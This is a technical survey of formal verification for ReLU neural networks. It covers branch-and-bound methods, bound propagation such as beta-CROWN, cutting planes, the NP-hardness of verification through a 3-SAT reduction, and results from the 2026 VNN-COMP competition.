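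Tjeng and colleagues therefore computed interval bounds first and solved linear programs only for the ReLUs that those bounds left unstable. On a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, where each pixel could change by up to 0.1, their method took an average of 3.5 seconds per image. When they computed l and u over all valid images instead of the small box around one image, the average rose to 58 seconds, and the solver examined about 650 cases per image instead of two. Replacing l and u in the inequalities with symmetric limits, −M and M, raised the average to 4,598 seconds, most of which was spent computing the bounds.

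The number of unstable ReLUs predicted the run time better than the total number of ReLUs did. The classifier above, which was trained to minimise a relaxed bound on the worst-case loss, had an average of 121 unstable ReLUs. A classifier with the same architecture, trained on adversarial examples, had 546 and took 136 seconds per image.

For the first of these classifiers, the team determined that exactly 4.38% of test images had a misclassified version in the box. A gradient-based attack had found one for 4.11% of the images. When the team allowed changes of up to 0.4, on a classifier trained for that distance, the attack found misclassified versions for 39.2% of images, while the true figure was 49.0%. On small digit classifiers, their method found the distance to the nearest counterexample 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex.

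They also applied the method to a colour-image classifier with 107,496 ReLUs, far more than any earlier complete verifier had handled, and reached the 20-minute limit on only 0.31% of the images. But the test was favourable, because training had again minimised a relaxed bound and the network misclassified 73% of unperturbed images.

### Exact reachable sets

Another complete method computes every output the network can produce on the region. *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (Xiang, Tran and Johnson, 2017) does this layer by layer, representing the possible values as a union of polytopes. An affine layer maps each polytope to another. The ReLUs then cut the resulting polytope wherever a pre-activation is zero, and set the negative coordinates of each piece to zero.

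In the example, the first layer turns the square into the diamond of pre-activations described earlier. The ReLUs keep the quarter where both coordinates are positive and map the other three onto its edges or the origin. The possible pairs (y1, y2) therefore form the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), so f = y1 + y2 is at most 2.

Once the output set has been computed, a verifier can check it against any number of output limits, and each verdict is exact whether or not the property holds. But a layer with n ReLUs can cut each polytope into as many as 2^n pieces, and the next layer may cut each piece again. The method also computes the whole output set exactly, even the parts that are far from violating the property.

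### Branch and bound

Branch and bound works only on cases where the property is still in doubt. Mixed-integer solvers already work this way, but verifiers designed for neural networks can bound each case with faster methods, such as backward linear bounds. Xu and colleagues describe the general procedure, which begins with the whole region as its only case.

1. Compute a lower bound on g over one of the open cases.
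2. If the bound is zero or more, the property holds throughout that case, so close it.
3. Otherwise, look for a counterexample. If there is one, the property is false and the search ends.
4. If neither the bound nor the search for a counterexample settles the case, split it in two and return to step 1.

The property holds once no open cases remain.

A verifier usually splits the problem into two cases, one with an unstable ReLU on and one with it off. In the example, three final cases are enough. The table gives an upper bound on f for each case, and a case closes when that bound is 2.5 or less.

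| Case | Linear upper bound on f | Maximum over the square | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | x1 + 2 | 3 | Split on x1 + x2 |
| x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 | 2 | Close |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 | 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 | 3 | Split on x1 − x2 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 2 | Close |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 2·x1 | 2 | Close |

When the first ReLU is off, the relaxed bound on the second is good enough for the verifier to close both activation patterns without splitting that case. In a large network, closing a case near the top of the tree can eliminate an enormous number of patterns.

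### Splitting the input instead

A verifier can also split the range of an input, which makes the region smaller and tightens the bounds on every pre-activation. Halving the example's square at x2 = 0 helps only a little. In the upper half, x1 + x2 lies in [−1, 2] and x1 − x2 lies in [−2, 1], so the triangle's upper lines give

f ≤ 2(x1 + x2 + 1)/3 + (x1 − x2 + 2)/3 = x1 + x2/3 + 4/3.

The maximum is 8/3, which is below 3 but still above 2.5. By symmetry, the lower half has the same bound.

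Halving at x1 = 0 is a better choice. The left half then has a bound of 4/3 and needs no further splitting. Halving the right half at x2 = 0 gives two squares, each with a bound of exactly 2.5, so this also proves the property with three final cases. But halving the input region could never prove f ≤ 2, which is also true. On a small square with sides of length h at the corner (1, 1), the triangle bound is 2 + h/2, which stays above 2 however small h becomes. Splitting on ReLUs proves f ≤ 2 with the same three cases as before.

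*Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2020) found that input splitting works reasonably well for the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs, but scales poorly to networks that process images. With hundreds or thousands of inputs, halving one input's range rarely fixes the state of any ReLU. Most verifiers for image classifiers therefore split on ReLUs.

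### Adding the split conditions to fast bounds

When a verifier splits on a ReLU, the ReLU becomes linear and the inputs must satisfy a new condition, such as x1 + x2 ≥ 0. Linear programs can use both facts, but ordinary backward bounds use only the linearity. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) includes the condition in backward bounds without calling a linear-programming solver.

Suppose the verifier is computing a lower bound on some function in a case where z ≥ 0. For any number β ≥ 0, subtracting βz cannot raise the function's value at any input in the case, so a lower bound on the new function is also a lower bound on the original. If the case requires z ≤ 0, the method adds βz instead. β-CROWN inserts these terms as the backward calculation reaches each layer, and uses gradient steps to choose β together with the slopes α of the lower lines.

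A lower bound on f shows the effect more clearly than the upper bound does. When both ReLUs in the example are on, f = 2·x1. The minimum of this expression over the whole square is −2, but the case contains only points with x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0. Using β = 1 for both conditions gives

2·x1 − (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 0,

which is the exact minimum of f in the case.

As with the slopes, every allowed value of β gives a sound bound. With the best α and β, and fixed l and u, the bound equals the one from a linear program with triangle relaxations and split conditions. Like α-CROWN, the method can get a tighter bound by also improving l and u.

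### Why the search is complete

A search that splits on ReLUs must end, because the network has finitely many of them and no path needs to split on the same one twice. After the last split on a path, at most one activation pattern remains, and a single linear program settles that case.

The case may also be empty, meaning that no input satisfies all its conditions. Xu and colleagues showed that a search using ordinary backward bounds can fail because it does not detect empty cases. In the example with a third ReLU, whose pre-activation is f − 1, one such case has the first two ReLUs off and the third on. The third pre-activation is then −1, but the case requires it to be at least zero. A bound computed without this requirement allows the third ReLU to output −1. The verifier may then be left with an apparent violation that no input can produce and no unstable ReLU to split on.

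Xu and colleagues solved this problem by calling a linear-programming solver when necessary. β-CROWN can detect the empty case without one. Subtracting β times −1 adds β to the lower bound, so the bound can grow without limit. This would be impossible if the case contained any input. Wang and colleagues used this fact to prove that branch and bound with β-CROWN is complete.

They tested the method on 300 robustness properties of three colour-image classifiers, with a limit of one hour per property. The table gives the results for the 100 properties of the network called Base. BaBSR and FSB are rules for choosing the next ReLU to split.

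| Method | Average time | Timeouts | Average number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs, BaBSR | 2,368 s | 36% | 1,021 |
| Xu and colleagues' backward bounds | 695 s | 17% | 119,523 |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR | 226 s | 6% | 509,609 |
| β-CROWN, FSB | 118 s | 3% | 208,018 |

The linear-programming verifier examined less than one case every two seconds, while the fastest version of β-CROWN examined about 1,800 per second. Part of this difference comes from graphics processors, which can bound many cases at once.

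Examining many cases with simple bounds can also work better than using a complicated relaxation once. On a small convolutional digit classifier, plain backward bounds verified 15.8% of 1,000 images. PRIMA, whose relaxation relates several neurons to each other, verified 59.8% in an average of 42 seconds. β-CROWN, which splits the problem into cases and bounds each one simply, verified 72.7% in 7 seconds. No sound verifier could have verified more than 73.2%, because attacks had found counterexamples for the other correctly classified images.

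### Choosing where to split

A poor split can leave two cases that are each almost as hard as the original. Wu and colleagues use the quantity (u + l)/(u − l), which they call the ReLU's polarity, to estimate how evenly a split will divide the work. A value near zero means the possible pre-activations extend about equally far on both sides of zero, so neither case is likely to be much harder than the other. An even split is particularly useful when several processors work in parallel. Two cases that take 150 and 160 seconds finish sooner than two that take 10 and 300, although the total work is the same.

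BaBSR gives every unstable ReLU a score that estimates how much splitting on it would improve the bound. FSB takes the ReLUs with the best scores, tries splitting on each, and keeps the one with the largest actual improvement. In Wang and colleagues' experiment on the Base network, testing the splits this way cut the number of cases by more than half.

*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* extends the trial to two successive splits, but only near the top of the search tree, where a bad choice matters most. One version counts how many other ReLUs become stable on each side of a split, a and b, and scores the split as ab/(a + b + 1), which favours balanced splits. A split that stabilises five ReLUs on each side scores about 2.3, while one that stabilises nine on one side and one on the other scores about 0.8.

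The benefit depended on the verifier and the problem. In Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, lookahead with BaBSR raised the number of solved problems from 30 to 47 on one set of 235, but changed the number by only −1 to +9 on four sets of 500 digit-classification problems. The time fell from 538 seconds to 66 on one hard problem but rose from 0.2 seconds to 2.5 on an easy one. In α,β-CROWN, which already used FSB, the method reduced the average time by 15% to 24% on problems that required a search, but solved only two more problems across six networks.

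Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, try to save time by not bounding every case along a path. The lower bound on g usually rises with each split, so they use its rate of increase to estimate how many splits the case will need. The verifier makes these splits together, then uses binary search to find the earliest point on the path where the case closes. It must still check the other side of every split made along the way.

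The lower bound doesn't always rise, because α,β-CROWN chooses new slopes in each case and may choose worse ones. The bound never fell along 72% of paths on a digit classifier with four hidden layers, and along at least 97% of paths on each of the other four networks. The method still reduced the average run time on all five networks, by 17% to 29% compared with α,β-CROWN, though some individual problems took up to 17% longer.

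### Learning from closed cases

A closed case can show that cases elsewhere in the tree contain no counterexample either. The verifier can express this as a cutting plane, an extra linear inequality that excludes part of the relaxation but no counterexample. Suppose it has closed the case in which the first ReLU is on and the second and third are off. If a1, a2 and a3 are the on-off variables from the mixed-integer program, the corresponding cut is

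a1 − a2 − a3 ≤ 0.

The inequality excludes only the combinations of zeros and ones with a1 = 1 and a2 = a3 = 0. It can also improve the bound before the verifier splits on these ReLUs, because it restricts the relaxed values between 0 and 1. GCP-CROWN lets fast bound propagation use general cutting planes by giving each inequality its own multiplier, as β-CROWN does for split conditions.

*Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (Davis and Wu, 2026) describes two ways to find cuts during a search. BICCOS, which α,β-CROWN uses, builds them from the states along branches that the verifier has closed. PICID, which Marabou uses, examines the proof that a case contains no counterexample and keeps only the splits responsible for the contradiction. A shorter list is more useful because it can rule out more cases. If a case closes after ten splits but the proof needs only three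 of them, the verifier can discard every other case that contains the same three states.

NeuralSAT applies the same idea through conflict learning, a standard technique in programs that solve logical formulas. It treats each ReLU's state as a true-or-false variable and records impossible combinations as logical clauses. A logic solver can then rule out or set other states without computing new bounds.

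Davis and Wu also look for such facts before the search begins. Their method turns each unstable ReLU on and then off, and computes quick bounds for each state. If one state is impossible, the other must hold everywhere. If one state forces another ReLU to be on or off, the verifier records that implication. In the example, adding the requirement f > 2.5 to this test would show that neither ReLU can be off, because f is at most 2 when either is off. Any counterexample would therefore have both ReLUs on, and a single linear program would finish the proof.

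During the search, a logic solver combines these implications and uses them to shorten new cuts. With a limit of 20 minutes per problem, the method reduced Marabou's timeouts on 163 ACAS Xu problems from 40 to 15. The number of properties Marabou proved rose from 102 to 137 on a set of digit classifiers and from 242 to 266 on a set of language-processing networks. On the language-processing networks, however, it found 575 counterexamples instead of 596, which Davis and Wu attribute to the changed order of the search. The gains were smaller in α,β-CROWN, which proved one to four more properties in each of four sets of 200. On one of these sets, the average number of cases fell from about 9,100 to 2,650, but the average proof time fell only from 17.9 to 16.1 seconds.

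Clip-and-Verify, a 2025 addition to α,β-CROWN, uses linear bounds to remove parts of the region that cannot contain a counterexample. The first bound in the example was f ≤ x1 + 2, so f can exceed 2.5 only where x1 > 0.5. A verifier can therefore discard the rest of the square and compute new bounds for x1 between 0.5 and 1. Both pre-activations now lie in [−0.5, 2], and each ReLU's upper line becomes y ≤ 0.8z + 0.4. Adding the two lines gives f ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8, which is at most 2.4. This proves the property without splitting on either ReLU.

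## Why can no verifier be fast on every network?

Tighter bounds, better splits and cutting planes often shorten a search, but none guarantees a short one. In the worst case, every additional unstable ReLU doubles the number of combinations to check. A cleverer method is unlikely to remove this difficulty, because a verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could also be used to quickly solve a large class of other problems for which nobody has found a fast algorithm.

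### 3-SAT and the class NP

"Fast" here means running in polynomial time, so that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. The standard example of a problem with no known polynomial-time algorithm is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to a set of variables makes every clause in a list true. Each clause joins three literals with "or", as in "a or b or not c", where a literal is a variable or its negation. With n variables there are 2^n assignments to try.

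A satisfying assignment for a 3-SAT formula is easy to check, though it may be hard to find. 3-SAT is therefore in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems in which every yes answer has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. 3-SAT is also NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. A problem that is both in NP and NP-hard is NP-complete. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm (the conjecture P ≠ NP).

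### Turning a formula into a network

We can prove that verification is hard by turning any 3-SAT formula into a network and a property that fails exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The construction below is close to one in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022).

The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The value of a literal is x if the variable appears as it is, and 1 − x if it is negated. The output F is the sum of these terms:

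- for each clause, ReLU(1 − the sum of its literals)
- for each variable, x − ReLU(2x − 1)

A clause term is zero when its literals add up to at least 1. A variable term is the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1, so it is zero only at those two values. No term is negative, so F can be zero only at a corner of the box where every clause has a true literal. Such a corner is a satisfying assignment.

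If the formula is unsatisfiable and the three variables in each clause are different, F is at least 1 everywhere (3-SAT stays NP-complete with this restriction). Rounding every input to 0 or 1 turns any point in the box into an assignment, which must make some clause false. All three literals of that clause are 0 after rounding, so before rounding they were d1, d2 and d3, the distances that the three inputs moved. The clause term is then at least 1 − (d1 + d2 + d3), and the terms for those three variables add d1 + d2 + d3.

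So the property F ≥ 1/2 holds on the box exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Writing down the network takes very little time, so a polynomial-time verifier would give a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT.

A small example illustrates the construction, though formulas with only two literals per clause are easy to solve. The clauses are "a or b", "not a or b" and "a or not b". If x1 represents a and x2 represents b, the clause terms are ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − x1).

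| (x1, x2) | a or b | not a or b | a or not b | Variable terms | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1/2, 1/2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The point (1, 1), which corresponds to the satisfying assignment with a and b both true, is a counterexample to F ≥ 1/2. Adding the clause "not a or not b" makes the formula unsatisfiable. The new term, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), raises F to 1 at (1, 1), and F is now at least 1 on the whole square.

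Before any splitting, the triangle relaxation cannot distinguish satisfiable from unsatisfiable 3-SAT formulas on these networks. The pre-activation 2x − 1 ranges from −1 to 1, so the triangle's upper bound is y ≤ x, and the relaxed variable term can be zero for every x. At the centre of the box, the three literals of each clause add up to 1.5, so the clause terms are zero too. The relaxed minimum is therefore 0 for every formula. Splitting on ReLU(2x − 1) separates x ≤ 1/2 from x ≥ 1/2, which amounts to trying "false" and "true" for that variable.

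### Short certificates for counterexamples

Deciding whether a counterexample exists is also in NP. One pass through the network checks a counterexample, but the counterexample may be too long to serve as the certificate, because its entries are real numbers that could need a huge number of digits.

An activation pattern avoids this difficulty. It takes one bit per ReLU, and a computer can check whether g falls below zero by solving the pattern's linear program in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange use this argument, and also derive from it that if any counterexample exists, then one exists with a reasonable number of digits.

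Deciding whether a counterexample exists is therefore NP-complete. Deciding whether the property holds is coNP-complete, so a short certificate exists whenever the property fails. Nobody knows a form of evidence that is always short when the property holds. The closed cases of a branch-and-bound search prove the property, but there may be exponentially many of them.

### The history of the proof

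Katz and colleagues published a reduction from 3-SAT in an appendix to *Reluplex* that uses the same clause terms but keeps each input close to 0 or 1 in a different way. For a small number ε, it computes ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) and requires the result to lie between 0 and ε.

Sälzer and Lange pointed out that this requirement holds for every x between 0 and 1. At x = 1/2, both ReLUs output 0. If every input is 1/2, the literals of each clause add up to 1.5, every clause counts as true, and the network has a "solution" even when the formula has none. They replaced the device with ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2, which is zero only at 0 and 1. A follow-up paper by Katz and colleagues had also repaired it. The 2017 proof had a second gap because it used the counterexample as a certificate without limiting its number of digits. The theorem was still correct, and *Verification of Neural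 Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) presents the corrected reduction.

Sälzer and Lange also showed that the problem is NP-hard even for very simple networks, a result they first published in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021). It stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for deeper networks in which every weight and bias is either zero, a fixed positive value or a fixed negative value.

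Verification can also be hard on a small region. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) proved in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that verification is coNP-hard on any region that contains a ball, however tiny, even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. They used networks without biases, in which halving the input halves the output. If any input has a positive output, so do scaled-down copies of it arbitrarily close to the origin. Shifting the network moves the problem to any chosen point. Shrinking the region around that point does not make any ReLU stable, because every ReLU switches between active and inactive at the point itself.

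### Formulas as a test for verifiers

The reduction turns formulas into networks, so it can also be used to generate test problems. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes how to build SAT ReLU networks from formulas with clauses of any length, and generates 96 verification problems this way. Each network has one hidden layer, with one ReLU per clause and two per variable. It has two outputs, one for the clauses and one for checking that every input is 0 or 1. The construction above instead adds everything into a single number.

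Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 competition included a SAT ReLU benchmark with 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas. An ordinary SAT solver can settle such a formula without using the network, so a verifier's verdict can be compared with the correct one even when the property is true and no counterexample exists.

### Approximate answers and complete lists

Approximating the minimum is also hard. The minimum of F is either 0 or at least 1, so an algorithm that always came within 0.4 of it would decide 3-SAT. Multiplying the output weights by a million widens the gap to a million. So unless P = NP, every polynomial-time bounding method must be extremely loose on some networks. This limit applies to any fast method, whereas the convex barriers described earlier apply to particular kinds of relaxation.

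Allowing an error proportional to the answer does not help either. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, recall that it is NP-hard to approximate a network's maximum over a polytope within any constant factor. They also show that computing the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in output to the change in input that caused it, is NP-hard with one hidden layer, and that approximating it within any factor is NP-hard with two. However, a polynomial-time algorithm can compute the constant exactly for input-convex networks, in which all weights after the first layer are nonnegative, if the change in input is measured as the sum of the absolute changes in its coordinates.

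An engineer may want a list of all the parts of the region where the property holds or fails, which is harder to produce than a yes-or-no verdict. In the construction above, the points with F < 1/2 form separate convex pieces, one around each satisfying assignment, so listing the unsafe pieces also gives the number of satisfying assignments. Computing that number is #P-complete, where #P is the class of problems of counting certificates instead of deciding whether one exists. The list can also be very long, since a formula with n variables can have up to 2^n satisfying assignments.

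### What makes verification easier?

The table shows how hard it is to decide whether a counterexample exists, depending on which features of the network stay fixed while the others grow.

| Inputs | Hidden layers | ReLUs per layer | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number | 1 | Any number | NP-complete |
| Fixed number | Fixed number | Any number | Polynomial time |
| 1 | Any number | 4 | NP-complete |
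| 1 | Any number | 2 or 3 | Unknown |
| 1 | Any number | 1 | Polynomial time |

The polynomial result for a fixed number of inputs comes from geometry. In a network with one hidden layer, each ReLU switches along a hyperplane, which is a line when there are two inputs. N hyperplanes in d dimensions divide the space into at most

C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, d)

pieces, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from N. Two lines make at most 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 pieces, as in the running example. Three lines make at most seven, so at least one of the eight patterns of three such ReLUs covers no area. For fixed d, the count grows only like N to the power d.

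*Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) uses this count to show that verifying a network with one hidden layer takes time polynomial in the number of neurons, if the region, the output limits, and the numbers of inputs and outputs stay fixed. The algorithm solves linear programs on each piece. Froese and colleagues give a similar algorithm for deeper networks, where each layer can cut every piece again. With h hidden layers of at most n ReLUs, the number of pieces grows at most like n to the power h·d.

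Ferlez and Shoukry also treat two-level lattice networks. Such a network computes N affine functions, takes the minimum over each of several chosen groups, and outputs the largest of these minima. The running example can take this form, because f is the maximum of 0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 and 2·x1. Two affine functions can change order only on the hyperplane where they are equal. Within each region between these hyperplanes, the order is fixed, so a single affine function determines the output. There are at most N(N − 1)/2 such hyperplanes per output, which again leads to a polynomial-time algorithm for a fixed number of inputs.

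Any continuous piecewise-affine function can take the two-level form, but converting a deep network to that form can make it exponentially larger. Some deep networks have exponentially many different affine pieces, and a lattice network has to compute each of those affine functions separately. Converting a deep network first is therefore not always a fast way to verify it.

These algorithms are consistent with the 3-SAT reduction because their running times grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and the reduction needs one input per variable. For a colour image with 3,072 inputs, the running-time polynomial for one hidden layer has an exponent above 3,000.

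### Can the exponent be avoided?

Froese and colleagues show that, even with one hidden layer, there is very unlikely to be an algorithm for which extra inputs only multiply the running time by a constant factor and leave the exponent of the network's size unchanged. Their proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a graph whose nodes have k colours contains k nodes, one of each colour, that are all connected to each other.

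The network has only k inputs, and each input selects a node of one colour by its number. The output has a narrow spike of height 1 wherever an input equals a node's number, and another wherever the sum of two inputs equals the sum of the node numbers at the ends of an edge. The numbers must be chosen so that no two pairs have the same sum. For example, if the nodes are numbered 1, 2, 4, 8, 13 and 21, a sum of 10 can only come from nodes 2 and 8. For three colours, the maximum output is 6 if the required nodes exist and at most 5 if they do not.

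The exponential time hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, is roughly that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes time exponential in n. If it is true, then for any fixed number of layers, the exponent in a verifier's running time must grow in proportion to the number of inputs. Going through the linear regions one by one is then close to the best strategy in the worst case.

If depth is unlimited, even one input is enough for NP-hardness, as both Froese and colleagues and *Additive Models Explained* (2025) prove. A single number can hold many truth values in its digits, and a deep network can extract them one after another. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, do this with only four ReLUs per layer. They write the input in base 4, with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false, so "true, false" becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. The unused digits leave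 gaps between the valid codes, and a continuous function needs those gaps to move from one digit's value to the next.

The network must also reject inputs that are not valid codes. Bournez and colleagues do this by repeating a small block of two ReLUs per layer, whose combined output is zero only close to the 2^n valid codes. With only one ReLU per layer, the output either never falls or never rises as the input grows, so evaluating the two ends of the input interval is enough to decide whether the property holds.

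Narrow networks can be even harder to analyse when they run repeatedly on their own output. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) studies such networks with four ReLUs per layer and no limit on the number of repetitions. It shows that no algorithm, however long it runs, can always approximate the lowest output such a network can reach with an error below 1/4.

### Worst cases and trained networks

If P ≠ NP, NP-hardness implies that every verifier will be slow on some networks, but not that a particular trained network is one of them. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. Their 300 ReLUs have 2^300 combinations of states, or about 2 × 10^90, but the hyperplane formula allows at most about 2 × 10^38 linear regions. Almost all of the combinations are therefore impossible or cover no volume, whatever the weights are.

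Even 10^38 cases would be far too many to check, so a practical verifier also has to rule out most of the existing regions, many at a time. If k ReLUs remain unstable and still matter, the property can be decided by solving at most 2^k linear programs. Katz and colleagues often needed to split on 10% of the ReLUs. For a network of 300 ReLUs, that would reduce the limit to 2^30, or about a billion, and bounds that rule out cases early can reduce the number further.

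## What can verifiers prove today, and at what cost?

We can infer little from NP-hardness about how hard it is to verify the networks people train. The best evidence on this comes from VNN-COMP, a yearly verification contest that has run competing tools on the same problems since 2020.

### How the competition works

Researchers and companies propose benchmarks, which are sets of related problems, and choose a time limit for each problem. The limits in one benchmark are supposed to add up to no more than six hours. The 2026 regular track contained the 24 benchmarks that at least half of the participants had voted for, with 3,373 problems and an average limit of 141 seconds per problem. An extended track had six more benchmarks, with 245 problems.

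Each team chose one of three Amazon cloud machines that cost the same to rent. One has 64 virtual CPUs and no GPU, while the other two have fewer virtual CPUs and one GPU each. Ten of the thirteen tools ran on the machine with 32 virtual CPUs and a 24 GB GPU.

A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets none for a timeout or "unknown", and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. A benchmark with 12 problems therefore counts as much as one with 1,080. Since 2025, tools have received no bonus for speed.

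Ladner and colleagues report these results for the regular track:

| Place | Tool | Score (out of 2,400) | Reported true | Counterexamples | Solved, of 3,373 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 |
| 2 | vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 1,991 |
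| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1,776 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 2,048 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 1,677 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 1,558 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 1,378 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 559 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 254 |

The winner solved 94% of the problems, including every problem in 13 of the 24 benchmarks. Some tools ranked lower more because they lacked features than because their methods were weak. Bright, for example, supports only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks and entered 11 benchmarks. Agate scored zero because a late bug corrupted its counterexamples.

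α,β-CROWN had also won the year before, when the contest was smaller. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven tools on 16 regular benchmarks, with NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. Both years' reports list the same version of NeuralSAT's code, so its fall to fourth place may mean only that other tools improved.

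The total of 3,164 solved problems depends heavily on one benchmark, safeNLP, which supplies almost a third of all the problems and whose networks have a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs. α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 safeNLP problems and 91% of the rest.

### How much can a simple method do?

SuperSimple is a basic verifier that Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, wrote as a baseline. It runs a gradient search for a counterexample, then tries to prove the property using backward linear bounds, first with fixed slopes and then with optimised ones. If neither step gives an answer, it reports "unknown". It never splits a problem into cases, and it ran on the machine without a graphics processor.

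SuperSimple solved 46% of the problems. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, so the elaborate search described earlier helps mainly with proofs. On a benchmark of malware classifiers, SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 problems. Kaulen suggests treating such benchmarks as largely solved, since they no longer separate good verifiers from basic ones.

SuperSimple proved no properties on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of colour photographs in 100 classes, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. The benchmark's proposers had already removed every image that plain backward bounds could verify, which partly explains SuperSimple's result. It would do better on images drawn at random. For the same reason, the winner's 80% on this benchmark is not an estimate of what share of ordinary photographs it could handle.

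### Why parameter count is a poor guide

The benchmarks differ enormously in the size of the network, the number of inputs that can vary and the size of the region:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Region | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | The square from −2 to 2 | 32 of 32 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Ranges of aircraft positions and speeds | 186 of 186 |
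| safeNLP | 4,000 | 30 | A box around reworded versions of a sentence | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Bearing life | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | Changes to a few sensor readings, or ranges for them | 62 of 62 |
| Indoor camera images | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | Camera moves of around 0.01 mm, or tiny turns | 99 of 100 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Small changes to every pixel | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | Changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 of 18 |
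| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Changes of 1/255 to every pixel | 123 of 200 |

α,β-CROWN proved every VGG16 property but left more than a third of the vision transformer problems unsolved, even though VGG16, a classifier of large photographs, has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger transformer.

About 124 million of VGG16's parameters are in its last three layers, which are large matrix multiplications. These matrices take memory and time to process, but they are fixed linear maps, so the verifier only has to split into cases for unstable ReLUs, which are active for some inputs in the region and inactive for others. When only a few pixels can vary, many ReLUs may keep one state throughout the region.

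Transformers also use attention, which computes how much each patch of an image should draw on the others. Attention multiplies quantities that each depend on the input, then applies exponentials and a division. These functions are curved, so fixing the state of every ReLU no longer makes the network affine, and one linear program no longer settles a case. The verifier must also bound these functions above and below by linear ones, and split their input ranges when the bounds are too loose.

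The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed this benchmark, kept the transformers tiny for that reason. They have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 images correctly. The team also removed images that quick bounds could verify and images for which an attack found a counterexample. Each remaining problem had a 100-second limit, compared with an average of 20 minutes for VGG16, so the comparison overstates how much of the difficulty comes from attention.

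ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but this result needs independent confirmation. The team had removed nearly all the images with known counterexamples, so a wrong proof could easily go unnoticed. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks and proved only one of the 50 unsatisfiable formulas in the SAT ReLU set.

Large parameter counts can also result from the file format. The biggest lattice networks have 67 million parameters because their proposer combined several separate computations into one fully connected network, which fills the matrices with zeros. These networks are easy to verify because they have only two inputs, and five tools solved every problem.

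Another benchmark, ReluSplitter, tests the effect of unstable ReLUs more directly. It includes both original networks and networks rewritten to have more unstable ReLUs while computing the same function. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck solved all 120 problems, NeuralSAT solved 108, and Bright solved 82.

### Where the tools still fail

α,β-CROWN left 209 regular-track problems without a correct answer. The vision transformers account for 77 of them, and most of the others also concern images: 40 on CIFAR-100, 23 on TinyImageNet (slightly larger photographs in 200 classes), 22 on a set of deliberately hard classifiers from certified training, and 9 on traffic signs.

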